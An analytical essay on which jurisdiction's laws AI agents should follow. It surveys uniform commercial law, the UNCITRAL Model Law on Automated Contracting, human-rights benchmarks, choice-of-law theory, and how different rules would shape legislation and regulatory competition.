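The convention doesn't cover auctions, most consumer purchases, contracts mainly for services, or sales of shares, ships, aircraft or electricity. Lawyers disagree about whether software counts as goods. Even for an ordinary sale of tiles, national law generally determines whether the contract is valid, who owns the tiles and who is liable if one injures somebody.

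A German case from 1995 shows that national law can matter even when the CISG governs a sale. A Swiss company had sold New Zealand mussels to a German buyer, who refused to pay because they contained more cadmium than German health authorities recommended. The CISG requires goods to be fit for their ordinary use, but the companies disagreed about whether German standards determined that. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a seller generally need not know the public safety rules of the buyer's country, unless the seller's own country has the same rules, the buyer has pointed them out or there are other special circumstances.

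### Choosing rules that no state enacted

UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute in Rome, published its Principles of International Commercial Contracts in 1994 and last revised them in 2016. They also cover matters outside the CISG, including services, the validity of contracts and time limits for claims. They are not a treaty. They apply mainly when the parties choose them, although arbitrators also use them to fill gaps in national law.

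The UNIDROIT Principles could have helped the British software company and the Italian customer who wanted to agree in advance on compensation for poor performance. Under the Principles, the injured company gets the agreed sum without proving its loss, but a judge or arbitrator can reduce the sum if it is grossly excessive. This rule is closer to Italian law than to English law.

Whether the companies can rely on this rule depends on how the court treats their choice. In 2015 the Hague Conference on Private International Law, an intergovernmental body, published principles for choosing the law that governs business contracts. Article 3 lets the parties choose rules that are generally accepted internationally or regionally as neutral and balanced, unless the law of the court's country provides otherwise. If a court followed Article 3, the UNIDROIT Principles could govern the contract in place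 of English or Italian law. But the Hague Principles are only a model, which courts don't have to follow.

Under Rome I, the EU's regulation on contracts, the parties must choose a country's law. They can write the UNIDROIT Principles into the contract, but the principles have the same status as any other clause. If English law governs the contract, an English judge might treat the agreed sum as a penalty and refuse to enforce it, whatever the principles provide. Under Article 3, by contrast, the English rule on penalties would apply only if it were an overriding mandatory rule.

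Arbitrators in most countries have more freedom than judges to apply non-state rules that the parties have chosen. An agent that proposes the UNIDROIT Principles as the rules governing a contract should therefore also propose arbitration.

### What businesses choose

Businesses rarely use their freedom to choose transnational rules. The International Chamber of Commerce in Paris, which runs one of the main arbitration courts, publishes figures on the contracts behind its cases. In the great majority of contracts that name a governing law, the companies chose a national one, most often English law. Transnational rules have usually accounted for a few percent at most. These companies had already agreed to arbitrate, so they could have chosen transnational rules.

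The evidence on the CISG is more mixed. In a survey Martin Koehler and Guo Yujun published in 2008, about 70% of the American and German lawyers who responded said they generally excluded it, compared with fewer than half of the Chinese lawyers. A later international survey by Ingeborg Schwenzer and Christopher Kee found that 13% always excluded it and another 32% sometimes did. Both surveys covered only lawyers who chose to answer, and lawyers mostly work on larger contracts. The convention is more likely to apply by default when a small firm buys tiles without consulting a lawyer, and many purchases by agents will probably be of this kind.

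Courts and arbitrators still use the convention. In 2025 UNCITRAL (2026) collected 82 decisions from 36 jurisdictions on its texts, and the CISG came up most often. The collection depends on a network of contributors, so it doesn't show how many sales disputes the convention governs worldwide.

Lawyers often exclude the CISG because they know their own country's law better. Familiarity matters less for an agent, which can read the convention as quickly as it reads a national code. But English law has centuries of decided cases on commercial contracts, and there are far fewer cases on the UNIDROIT Principles, so an agent that expects a dispute may have good reason to prefer English law.

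### A model law for automated contracts

In 2024 UNCITRAL adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which covers contracts that AI agents and simpler programs make or carry out. A model law is a template for legislation and has no legal force until a legislature enacts it.

UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide for legislators. Under Article 5, a contract isn't invalid merely because no human reviewed what the system did. Article 6 extends similar protection to contracts written in computer code and to terms that depend on changing data, such as a market price. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on who is responsible for a system's actions. If they don't, the actions count as those of the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected.

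Article 8 limits this last rule. Suppose an agent that buys supplies for a 20-room hotel orders 40,000 towels instead of 40. The order counts as the hotel's, but the supplier can't rely on it if the hotel could not reasonably have expected the mistake and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the hotel didn't expect it.

Courts have had to settle such disputes without a rule of this kind. In 2017 a fault on Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, let a trading company's program sell ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and the company sued. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled for the company, after looking mainly at what the person who wrote the program had known.

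The Model Law leaves most other questions to national law. Article 2 preserves whatever rules a country has on the design and use of automated systems. According to the guide, these include AI regulation, data protection and consumer law. Article 5 doesn't make a contract's content lawful, so a sale of stolen goods stays illegal even when two agents arrange it. Article 10 generally prevents anyone from escaping the consequences of breaking a law on the grounds that a machine did it. None of these articles determines which country's law applies.

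UNCITRAL's September 2026 list of enactments shows no country as having adopted the Model Law. Five countries, including China and Malaysia, enacted older UNCITRAL model laws in 2025. Mauritius's 2026 act recognizes contracts between automated systems, but its wording comes from a 2005 UN convention, and it adds no rule like the Model Law's Article 7 on who is responsible.

Countries may adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts later. More than 100 jurisdictions have adopted its 1996 model law on electronic commerce, according to the Slaw article *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. In 2025 the Commonwealth, a group of mostly former British territories, produced its own model law to help members adopt the newer texts. The Commonwealth law also covers automated contracting, according to the Cambridge International Law Journal.

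Companies could meanwhile put much of the Model Law into their contracts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner drafted terms for this with UNCITRAL in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (2026), because they expect legislation to take time. Two companies could list the systems they allow each other to use and promise not to challenge a deal merely because no human supervised it. They could also define an unexpected outcome as one that falls outside the purposes set in the contract, that the parties could not reasonably expect, or that departs from the user's settings. But according to the draft's commentary, a contract term can't determine whether an automated contract is legally valid. According to ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026), the commission told its staff in July to keep working on such terms with the European Law Institute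 and others.

### Human rights as a shared standard

Commercial rules govern what the parties to a contract owe each other. They don't cover how an agent should treat people outside the contract, so some researchers have turned to human rights law, which most countries accept at least in part.

Human rights treaties bind states, and Just Security points out that companies' own human rights commitments are voluntary. A developer that trained an agent to follow these treaties would give it duties that the developer doesn't have. That may be a good idea, but the developer would still be choosing the agent's values, even if it took them from treaties that others wrote.

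*Can AI Agents Be Aligned with Human Rights?* (Vazquez Llorente, Javed and Prabhakaran, 2026) describes an experiment at Google on whether the Universal Declaration of Human Rights could guide a model's training. Two small models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5-mini, judged 100 simulated cases in which an agent had failed at a task. They used either a list of human rights principles or AIR 2024, a list of AI risks compiled from eight government policies and 16 company guidelines.

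In one case, an agent checked whether anyone had already invented its user's surgical suture. It missed a description in a Japanese manual and wrongly concluded that the user could patent the suture. The judges spotted the mistake with both lists. The feedback under AIR 2024 was to add disclaimers and recommend a patent attorney, while the feedback under the human rights list was to consult medical experts as well as lawyers, and to consider licensing that would keep the suture affordable in poor countries.

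The choice of list changed the feedback, and the human rights list drew more attention to people outside the conversation. The researchers treat this as a stand-in for training and did not show that an agent trained on such feedback would behave better. The suture example also raises a question of loyalty, because a user who asked for a patent search may not welcome advice on giving up some of the patent's value.

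*UDHRBench* (2026) tested how well existing models respect these rights and found that they seldom rejected a right openly. More often, they used neutral-sounding reasoning to reach a conclusion that violated it. In one scenario, a government wanted to seize Indigenous burial grounds to build a hospital serving 50,000 people. ChatGPT-5 prioritized the community's rights, while Grok favored building the hospital.

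Another of its examples of misalignment is more doubtful. ChatGPT-5 said that a court should use illegally obtained evidence that conclusively proves guilt. American courts usually exclude evidence from illegal police searches, but the European Court of Human Rights has held since 1988 that using such evidence doesn't automatically make a trial unfair. The benchmark's annotators had to rely strictly on the Universal Declaration, which doesn't mention illegally obtained evidence.

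Scoring an answer is also hard because one restriction can affect several rights. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) used a model to write scenarios that were each meant to restrict one right. Many also restricted others, and the rights in Articles 19 to 21, on expression, assembly and political participation, often appeared together. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) handles this by labeling each scenario in several ways, including by the kind of duty involved and whether the failure lies in a structure, a process or an outcome. These labels help show where a model goes wrong, but they don't determine which right should prevail.

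Vazquez Llorente and her coauthors accept that legal cultures rank conflicting rights differently. They suggest rules that would stop an agent from weighing those rights on its own and direct it to court decisions and frameworks that fit the context. This is sensible, but the agent must still decide which country's court decisions to consult.

### Where shared rules exist

Uniform rules work best where businesses trade often and mostly want predictability. The UN sales convention (CISG) gives many companies a shared sales law that they don't have to negotiate. In payments, banks write the International Chamber of Commerce's rules into letters of credit, under which a bank pays the seller once the shipping documents match the agreed terms. An agent could check those documents without choosing a national law, although it would still need to check for sanctions. Banks adopted these rules without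 waiting for legislatures, whereas a 1988 UN convention on international bills of exchange is still not in force.

Shipping has treaties on lost and damaged cargo, but countries have joined different versions of them. The Rotterdam Rules of 2008 were meant to replace these versions with a single text but have not entered into force. UNCITRAL scheduled a signing in October 2026 for another convention, on documents that represent goods in transit. An agent arranging a shipment therefore has shared rules to follow, but it must first find out which set applies to the voyage.

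No comparable body of rules covers most crime, speech, privacy or tax. Tax treaties mostly divide the right to tax between two countries, and each country keeps its own rates. The agent selling tiles to Osaka can use the CISG for the contract, but it still has to consult Spanish and Japanese law on customs and tax.

Commercial law does not help with the report on the German man, because he has no contract with anyone involved. Human rights law protects both his privacy and the user's freedom of expression. The United States, Germany and France have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which contains both rights, but the UAE has not. Despite sharing this treaty, American and German courts reach different results about old convictions.

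Even a single human rights court can accept different results in different countries. In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights upheld German rulings that let media archives keep naming two men convicted of murdering the actor, the crime that led to the eDate case. In 2023 it upheld a Belgian order requiring the newspaper *Le Soir* to remove a driver's name from its online report of a fatal crash in 1994. The facts differed, but in both cases the court left much of the balancing between privacy and press freedom to national judges. An agent that followed European human rights law would therefore still have to choose which country's balance to apply.

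## The view that no single rule can work

Every candidate rule so far has handled some cases badly. Some legal scholars think the search for a better one is a mistake, because there is no neutral way to rank states that each have a real claim over the same act.

### Currie and the judge with no stake

Brainerd Currie, an American law professor, made this argument about courts in *Notes on Methods and Objectives in the Conflict of Laws* (1959). He used the example of a married woman in Massachusetts who guarantees her husband's debts to a merchant in Maine. Some states used to release wives from such contracts. If Massachusetts releases them and Maine doesn't, Massachusetts has a reason to protect the woman and Maine has a reason to see its merchant paid. If only Maine releases them, there is no conflict, because Maine's rule exists to protect wives who live in Maine. But a judge who automatically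 applied the law of the place where the parties made the contract might still release her, which would hurt the merchant without serving either state's policy.

Currie thought judges could resolve the second version by asking what each law was for. In the first version, they would have to decide whose policy mattered more, which he called "a political function of a very high order". He thought courts in a democracy had neither the authority nor the information to do this, so a court should apply its own state's law whenever that state had a real interest.

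In *The Disinterested Third State* (1963), Currie considered what a court should do when its own state has no interest in the case. In 1958 a New York passenger died in a plane crash in Massachusetts, which capped damages for a death at $15,000. New York's constitution forbade such caps. Currie would have had each of these states' courts apply its own law, so the family's compensation would depend on where it sued. A Connecticut judge could not have settled the conflict that way, because Connecticut had no interest in the case. Currie advised such a judge to dismiss the case if that was fair, or to look for a reading of the two laws that removed the conflict.

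He praised a Maryland judge for finding one. A couple from Maine had collided with a Maryland company's truck in North Carolina. The wife sued the company, which wanted the husband to pay a share. North Carolina allowed this, but Maine did not let wives sue their husbands, even indirectly. Maine's rule was meant to keep lawsuits out of marriages and to stop couples from cheating insurers. The judge saw little danger of either, since the husband was suing the company too and had no wish to be found at fault. The judge therefore applied North Carolina law without having to rank it against Maine's.

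An AI agent is in the Connecticut judge's position on every task. It can decline the task or look for a reading that removes the conflict, but it has no law of its own to apply by default. A designer could give it one, such as the deployer's. But Currie wanted judges to prefer their own state's law because that state had created their court, and that doesn't apply to software built by a company.

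Currie thought Congress could do the ranking for the American states, but no legislature can do it for California and Germany. The American Law Institute's *Tentative Draft No. 3* (2022), part of a new Restatement of choice of law, points out that international law has no rule for deciding which country's law gets priority when several overlap.

### Berman's case for overlap

Paul Schiff Berman, another American law professor, is less troubled by overlapping laws. In *Global Legal Pluralism*, a 2007 article he expanded into a book in 2012, he argued that overlap is permanent because people belong to several communities at once, and neither firm borders nor universal rules will remove it. He also thought overlap could be useful, since people who fail with one authority can try another, and each authority has to consider the others.

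For example, Chile's former dictator Augusto Pinochet had immunity at home when British police detained him in London in 1998 at the request of a Spanish judge. Britain eventually sent him home because of his health, but Chile's courts removed his immunity a few months later. He died without a conviction, but the Spanish case had probably made it easier for Chilean judges to act.

Berman wanted procedures for managing conflict, such as leaving room for local variation, as the European Court of Human Rights does with old convictions. This suits courts and governments, which can argue for years, but an agent usually has only minutes to decide whether to publish the report. Still, his view gives designers a reason for caution, because if one company's agents handled millions of tasks under a single governing law, other states' laws would lose much of their influence without anyone having argued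 against them.

*The Law-Following AI Framework*, by Katalina Hernandez Delgado, uses legal pluralism to challenge O'Keefe and colleagues' claim that law is a more legitimate guide for AI than values chosen by developers. Hernandez Delgado argues that law can reflect the biases of dominant groups and may not fit the transnational settings where AI operates. The objection is only a few lines long and doesn't show that conflicts between laws are common enough to defeat the proposal.

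Hernandez Delgado also argues that an agent following the spirit of a law has to work out the law's purpose, and that this requires the kind of moral reasoning that following the law was supposed to avoid. This objection applies to Currie's method and seems partly right. The Maryland judge did need judgment, but he was asking what Maine's law was meant to prevent, which is a narrower question than what he thought was fair.

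### Fifty-two jurisdictions, several methods

American courts have not agreed on a method for choosing which law applies. In the early twentieth century, they mostly applied the law of the place where an injury happened or where the parties made a contract. Symeon Symeonides, who surveyed their decisions every year for three decades, tracks the later changes across the 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico in the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Choice-of-Law Methodologies* (2022). More than half of these jurisdictions had dropped the old rule for injuries by 1978. By 2022, only nine still used it for injuries and ten for contracts.

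No single method replaced them. The American Law Institute's draft counts 24 jurisdictions that in early 2015 decided injury cases under its second Restatement, which applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the issue. Other jurisdictions compare state interests, choose the law they consider better, or mix several methods. Coyle, Dodge and Simowitz (2024) found in *Choice of Law in the American Courts in 2023* that no state changed its method that year.

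Even one court can have trouble settling on a method. Symeonides lists 12 injury cases that Rhode Island's Supreme Court decided between 1968 and 2011. In some it asked which law was better, in some it relied on the Restatement, and in others it combined the two approaches. In 2022 it extended this mixture to contracts. A bank had sued a couple nine years after they defaulted on a loan. The loan agreement had a clause selecting Connecticut law, which allowed six years to sue, while Rhode Island allowed ten. The court set the clause aside and called Rhode Island's rule better because it gave the bank more time.

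These states share a constitution and mostly a common legal tradition, so countries are unlikely to agree on a method more than they have. But disagreement about method doesn't prove that every method is bad, and results may differ less than methods do. Sedler, a law professor who reviewed cases from states that had abandoned the old rules, concluded that their courts were reaching fairly uniform results whatever method they said they were using.

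### Five demands on a rule

One way to test the skeptical view is to list what a good rule should do:

- It always gives an answer.
- It slights no state with a strong claim, either by breaking that state's law or by ignoring an important freedom the state protects.
- It leaves useful acts open.
- The parties can know in advance which law it selects.
- No one can manipulate it.

The table applies these demands to the candidate rules. The last row is the case-by-case approach that many American courts use.

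| Rule | Always answers | Slights no strong claim | Leaves useful acts open | Known in advance | Resists manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative compliance | No: a duty can contradict a ban | Partly: obeys bans, ignores freedoms | No: one state's ban is enough | Partly: the list of laws may be long | No: any connected state can add a ban |
| Deployer's law | Yes: one home state | No: ignores the place of harm | Mostly: only one state's bans count | Partly: strangers may not know the deployer | No: the company can move |
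| User's law | Mostly: fails with several users | No: ignores the place of harm | Mostly: only one state's bans count | Partly: strangers may not know the user | No: users can travel or lie |
| Affected party's law | Partly: many people may be affected | Partly: ignores the user's state | Partly: poor for public posts | Partly: the person may be unknown | Mostly: the deployer can't move the victim |
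| Baseline with exceptions | Mostly: overriding rules can collide | Partly: protects bans better than freedoms | Mostly: if exceptions stay few | Partly: states dispute what overrides | No: states can relabel ordinary rules |
| Uniform rules | No: little on crime or speech | Mostly: member states agreed to them | Mostly: written to help trade | Mostly: one published text | Mostly: no state can rewrite them alone |
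| Case by case | Yes: someone always decides | Partly: hears every claim, rejects some | Mostly: a ban must first be selected | No: depends on the decider | Partly: no single fact settles it |

Every row has at least one weakness, but the entries are judgments about typical cases. For a hotel booking in Lisbon, several of these rules would do well on all five demands.

### A small proof and a survey of failures

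A small part of the skeptical view can be proved. Two states' laws can contradict each other so that any act breaks one of them, as with the bank's records. If both states have strong claims, any rule that settles the conflict must override one of those claims.

The same problem can arise without contradictory duties. If California's interest in open trials counts as a strong claim, the agent slights Germany by publishing the German man's conviction and California by leaving it out. A designer could avoid the proof's conclusion by deciding that an agent doesn't slight a state if it fairly considers the state's claim before rejecting it. Many judges would accept that, but the losing state might not.

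The rest of the table lists failures but does not prove that every rule must fail. The economist Kenneth Arrow published an impossibility proof about voting in 1951. He stated his conditions exactly and showed that no method of ranking three or more options from voters' rankings could meet them all. The table covers only seven rules, and terms such as "useful" and "strong claim" are too vague for such a proof.

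Some of the demands also conflict less than they seem to. Predictable rules are often easy to manipulate, because a company that knows in advance which fact decides the law may try to change that fact. But the company can't change where the man lives, even if it knows he lives in Germany, so a rule based on his residence can be both predictable and hard to manipulate.

### Courts manage without a theory

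Courts have to decide choice-of-law cases even while scholars disagree. *Choice of Law in the American Courts in 2025* (Coyle, 2026) covers a range of cases, including disputes over where cryptocurrency is located and over exploding e-cigarette batteries.

The American Law Institute thinks there is now enough experience to write clearer rules. Its 1934 Restatement gave predictable answers that often seemed arbitrary, while the second, from 1971, gave judges a long list of factors but no guidance on how to weigh them. The new draft bases its rules on how courts resolve particular kinds of conflict. Members approved the introductory sections in 2022 and chapters on contracts, agency and business organizations in May 2026, according to the institute's *Annual Meeting Daily Update* (2026).

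This is good evidence that people can settle these conflicts tolerably well, but an agent can't simply copy the courts, because it has no state of its own. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Choice of Law*, most courts that compare state interests apply their own state's law when those interests truly conflict.

### Cutting the case into questions

A court can apply different laws to different questions in the same case. This practice is called dépeçage, from the French for cutting something up.

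*Babcock v. Jackson* (1963), a New York case that Currie admired, shows how this works. Georgia Babcock was hurt in Ontario while riding in her New York neighbors' car. Ontario barred passengers from suing their drivers, but New York's highest court let her sue under New York law. The court added that Ontario law would usually determine whether the driver had been careless. A court could therefore apply Ontario's rules on driving and New York's rules on who may sue to the same accident.

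For the report on the German man, California law could govern the contract between the user and the deployer, UAE law the user's criminal liability, and German law the man's privacy claim. Dividing the questions this way is better than applying one law to all three, and it explains why some of the candidates seem right for one purpose and wrong for another.

But the agent still has to decide whether to include the conviction, and it can't follow German law for the claim and California law for the statement that gives rise to it. Dividing the case reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. It can also produce a result that no legislature wanted. Suppose one state makes it easy to win a lawsuit but caps damages, while another makes it hard to win but has no cap. A court that combines the easy standard with unlimited damages gives the claimant more than either state would.

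### An acceptable procedure and who writes it

The most practical reply to the skeptics is that an agent needs an acceptable procedure, even if no procedure is uniquely correct. Countries drive on the left or the right, and either works as long as everyone knows which. Some judges take the same view of choice of law. West Virginia's highest court wrote "we still prefer a rule" when it rejected the second Restatement's long list of factors.

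Nobody loses much when a country picks which side of the road to drive on, but a choice-of-law procedure regularly disadvantages some groups. If agents follow the deployer's law, for example, those groups include people in countries without large AI companies, who may reasonably ask who chose the procedure.

If the developer chose which law prevails, a private company is ranking states' laws. Currie thought even judges should not do this, and judges at least hold public office and explain their decisions. He also preferred that judges present such decisions as interpretations of a statute, so that a legislature that disagreed could amend the statute. A developer can build its ranking into a model's training, where no legislature would see it. O'Keefe and colleagues' objection to developers choosing values for everyone applies fully here. Kolt and colleagues similarly complain that companies'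 decisions about the principles in their AI specifications are often opaque and get too little public input.

Leaving the choice to users, courts or legislatures also has problems. Users would often choose whichever law allowed what they wanted, and their choice could not fairly bind the man in Germany. Courts usually rule after the harm has happened, and courts in different countries may disagree. Legislatures have the best claim to choose, but without a treaty each can decide only for its own country. Until they agree on one, developers can't avoid the choice. A company that tells its agent only to "comply with applicable laws" leaves the ranking to the model, and nobody may know that ranking until a conflict arises.

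A developer could at least publish its procedure, let governments and the public object, and change it when legislatures agree on something better. It could also borrow rules from public bodies where such rules exist. A company that used Rome II, the EU's regulation on civil wrongs, would rely on a ranking that elected governments had negotiated, though it would still prefer Europe's approach to California's. But Rome II leaves out privacy and defamation, so the company would have to write its own rule for the German man.

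## How each rule would change what states legislate

A rule about which laws AI agents obey would affect which laws legislatures pass. A ban becomes more powerful if agents everywhere follow it, and less powerful if companies can escape it by moving. Some of these changes would happen without anyone planning them, while others would depend on governments deliberately using obedient agents, which so far is conjecture.

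### Two hundred vetoes

Under cumulative compliance, any state whose law applies can stop an act by forbidding it. Suppose the laws of 200 states apply, and each state independently has a 1% chance of forbidding a given act. The chance that all of them permit it is 0.99^200, or about 13%. The agent would therefore have to refuse about 87% of such acts, even though on average only two states forbid each one.

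Countries' laws are not independent, because countries copy each other, inherit laws from the same empires, or legislate together as EU members do. If the 200 states formed 20 groups of ten, with identical laws within each group, the figure would rise to 82%.

Bans also cluster on certain subjects. Many countries restrict gambling, alcohol and insults to religion, but hardly any forbid booking a dentist's appointment. Suppose 90% of acts are legal in every state, and each state forbids any given act in the other 10% with a probability of 10%. Each state still forbids 1% of all acts on average, but an agent that obeys every state's law can now do about 90% of them. It loses almost all of the contested 10%, which would include a lot of political speech.

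The number of states that count also matters a great deal:

| Assumption | Probability that every state counted permits the act |
|---|---:|
| 200 states with independent laws | 13% |
| 200 states in 20 groups with identical laws | 82% |
| 200 states, with bans only on a contested tenth of acts | 90% |
| 40 connected states with independent laws | 67% |
| 4 connected states with independent laws | 96% |

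The report on the German man is connected with about four states, and the melatonin advertisement on the forum with about 40. A long task is more likely to be blocked than a single act. If a job requires 20 separate acts, each connected with four states and none replaceable, an agent can finish it only about 45% of the time.

These vetoes would also make repealing a law less worthwhile. If two connected states forbid an act and one repeals its ban, the agent still has to refuse, so a long campaign for repeal could succeed at home without changing what agents do across borders.

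Property lawyers call a similar problem the anticommons, in which a resource is underused because too many people can block its use. It is the opposite of the overuse that occurs in a commons, such as an open fishery, when too many people can use the resource. The law professor Michael Heller popularized the idea in 1998 with the example of Moscow, where shops stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks outside. Different bodies held the rights to sell, lease and occupy the same shop, and a trader needed all of them to agree.

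The economists James Buchanan and Yong Yoon modeled the loss in 2000, using the example of a parking lot. Suppose drivers need a ticket from every owner of the lot, each owner independently sets the price that earns it the most, and demand falls in a straight line as the total price rises. With one owner, drivers use half as many spaces as they would if parking were free. With two owners they use a third as many, and with n owners 1/(n + 1) as many, because each owner ignores the income that the others lose when it raises its price.

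State bans are harder to get around than the charges set by a parking lot's owners. The owners want some drivers to come, and they could sell the lot to one buyer. A state that bans an act usually wants nobody to do it, and a user can't buy an exemption from a criminal law. States can agree by treaty to permit an act, but that usually takes years.

Anticommons sometimes do less damage than the theory predicts. Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg warned in 1998 that overlapping patents could hold up medical research. When John Walsh, Charlene Cho and Wesley Cohen surveyed about 400 academic researchers in 2005, only about 1% reported that patents had delayed a project by more than a month, and none had abandoned one. But only about 5% regularly checked for patents. Many scientists seem to have avoided the problem by ignoring patents, which a law-following agent can't do.

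### Strict laws that spread

Companies already follow some strict laws in places where they don't have to. In 1995 the political scientist David Vogel named one version of this the California effect. California had tighter limits on car emissions than the rest of the United States, and federal law let other states adopt them. Carmakers built cleaner cars because they needed to keep selling in California, and then had less reason to oppose the same limits elsewhere. Vogel thought trade could therefore produce a "race to the top" in standards.

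In 2012 the law professor Anu Bradford described a Brussels effect, in which EU rules spread around the world through companies' own decisions. She gave five conditions for it:

- The regulating state has a large market.
- It has the capacity to write and enforce detailed rules.
- It chooses strict rules.
- The rules apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers.
- Companies find it easier to follow one standard everywhere than to make separate versions.

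Cumulative compliance would remove the need for most of these conditions. An agent would obey Iceland's ban as readily as the EU's, even though Iceland has a tiny market and could not punish a foreign deployer. Only the law's strictness and the difficulty of making separate versions would still matter. The ban would affect only readers in Iceland unless the agent couldn't hide the page from them alone, in which case everyone would get the Icelandic version.

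Researchers have tested the California effect by checking whether countries adopt the standards of the countries they export to. Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski studied 108 countries over seven years and found that companies adopted ISO 14001, a voluntary standard for environmental management, more often where their country's main export markets had adopted it. In a later study of 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002, Prakash, Brian Greenhill and Layna Mosley found that countries that exported to places with strong labor laws tended to have stronger labor laws. The link to how those countries treated workers in practice was weaker.

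*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites a similar result for cars from Richard Perkins and Eric Neumayer, who found that countries with more multinational companies and more imports were more likely to have strict emission standards. All three studies found correlations, and countries that trade a lot with strict countries may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure.

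The GDPR changed some behavior outside Europe, but many companies kept separate privacy terms for European users. Christian Peukert and three colleagues tracked more than 110,000 websites from a year before the law took effect in 2018 until six months afterwards. Websites cut back their use of outside technology companies, including sites that the GDPR did not cover. But Jens Frankenreiter found that many American online services had privacy policies that gave European users rights that Americans didn't get.

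### A forecast for the AI Act

While the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung tried to predict how far it would spread. They thought companies would also sell some EU-compliant products in other countries, especially in the categories the act calls high-risk, which made up an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market. They expected the effect to be strongest for medical devices, machinery, some software for managing workers and some legal technology.

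Siegmann and Anderljung based their reasoning mostly on cost. A company that has to change a basic feature early in development must maintain two separate products from then on, and selling the compliant one everywhere may be cheaper. The European Commission estimated that the high-risk rules would cost 6–10% of the investment in developing a system, and a study it had commissioned put the figure at up to 17%. Siegmann and Anderljung expected less effect on products that companies already tailor to each region, such as credit scoring.

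They expected the act's bans to have little effect abroad. A ban takes a product off the EU market, so there is no compliant version to sell elsewhere, and the company can keep selling the banned one outside Europe. Under cumulative compliance, however, bans would spread more easily than any other kind of law, because an agent can obey a ban by refusing.

They also thought other governments would copy parts of the act, with China more likely to do so than the United States. Companies that already comply with a strict rule sometimes lobby for it elsewhere, so that local competitors face the same costs. The paper identified only one EU rule that had clearly spread this way, a scheme for environmental management and auditing.

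The main forecast cannot be tested yet, because the EU has postponed most of the high-risk rules. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a regulation called the AI Omnibus took effect six days before that date and moved the start to 2 December 2027. CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* reports that the rules for high-risk AI inside products such as toys and lifts will not apply until 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley points out that most of the high-risk rules will no longer apply directly to machinery, one of the categories where Siegmann and Anderljung had expected them to spread.

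Other parts of the act started on time. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that duties to tell people about AI have applied since August, apart from a narrow exception for labeling by older systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, the EU has also added a ban, effective December 2026, on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

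The Omnibus shows that a strict regulator can come under pressure to relax its own rules. The EU presented the changes as a way to cut burdens and protect European competitiveness. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) says the act demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they mainly gave the EU more time.

Companies have also responded to European rules by keeping products out of Europe. Apple said in June 2026 that EU regulators had rejected all its proposals for bringing its Siri AI assistant to iPhones and iPads in the EU, and it gave no launch date (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). The EU blamed Apple for the delay (ABC News, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). The dispute was over the Digital Markets Act, a competition law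 for the largest technology companies, not the AI Act. Meta launched its AI assistant in the United States in 2023 but not in the EU until March 2025, and at first it offered Europeans only text chat.

These delays fit another of Siegmann and Anderljung's guesses, that much of the Digital Markets Act would not spread because companies could treat Europe separately at low cost. A deployer could likewise switch off particular functions of a law-following agent in strict countries. This would protect users elsewhere from those countries' bans, but people in the strict countries would get a worse product, and some of the agent's acts would still have effects there whatever the deployer did.

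### Lax laws that attract companies

If agents followed only their deployer's home law, governments would have a reason to offer permissive laws, as some US states did to attract credit card lenders. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that a national bank could charge customers in other states whatever interest its home state allowed. South Dakota removed its limits on interest in 1980, and Citibank moved its credit card business there from New York. Delaware passed a similar law in 1981 and attracted several other banks. A state that kept its limits could no longer protect its residents from out-of-state lenders, and it gave its own banks a reason to leave.

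Critics call this a race to the bottom. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1933 that American states had competed for company registrations in a race "not of diligence but of laxity". William Cary, a former head of the US securities regulator, made a similar complaint about Delaware in 1974. The law professor Ralph Winter replied that investors would pay less for shares in a company whose home law let managers cheat them, so managers had a reason to choose good law. Robert Daines found some support for Winter's argument in share prices from 1981 to 1996, when Delaware companies were worth more relative to their assets than other American companies. Guhan Subramanian later found that this advantage had disappeared.

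Winter's argument covers only people who deal with the company. Customers might pay less for an agent whose home law let it overcharge them, but the man in Germany isn't a customer. A country could offer deployers strong consumer protection and almost no privacy for strangers, and both would probably attract business. The race to the bottom is therefore most worrying for affected parties.

Under a home-law rule, states might still loosen their laws more slowly than critics expect. When Adam Jaffe and his colleagues reviewed the evidence in 1995, they found little sign that environmental rules had badly hurt American manufacturers' ability to compete. Other costs usually mattered more. AI companies also need engineers, electricity and investors, which a small country with lax laws may lack. But a company can leave its engineers in California and set up a subsidiary elsewhere as the official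 deployer, much as shipowners use flags of convenience. To prevent this, a home-law rule would have to be based on where people actually run the agent.

### Costs that fall on foreigners

If agents obeyed only their user's law, legislatures would have a different reason to neglect people abroad. Voters want protection from other people's agents but may not mind what their own agents do overseas. Antitrust law also offers a precedent for this in the Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918, which lets American exporters cooperate in ways that would otherwise be illegal, as long as they don't restrain trade at home. Foreign buyers then have to rely on their own governments for protection. In 1988 the European Court of Justice held that European competition law could cover foreign wood-pulp producers that agreed on prices for European customers. An agent that followed only its user's law would ignore European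 law and help fix the prices.

If agents followed the affected party's law, legislatures would be tempted to protect their residents too much, because foreign users and publishers would bear much of the burden of a broad privacy or defamation law. A small country would have to be more careful, since deployers might stop serving it, but a large one could go further. An overprotective law might still be better than one that ignored the victims, because a legislature at least hears from the people it protects.

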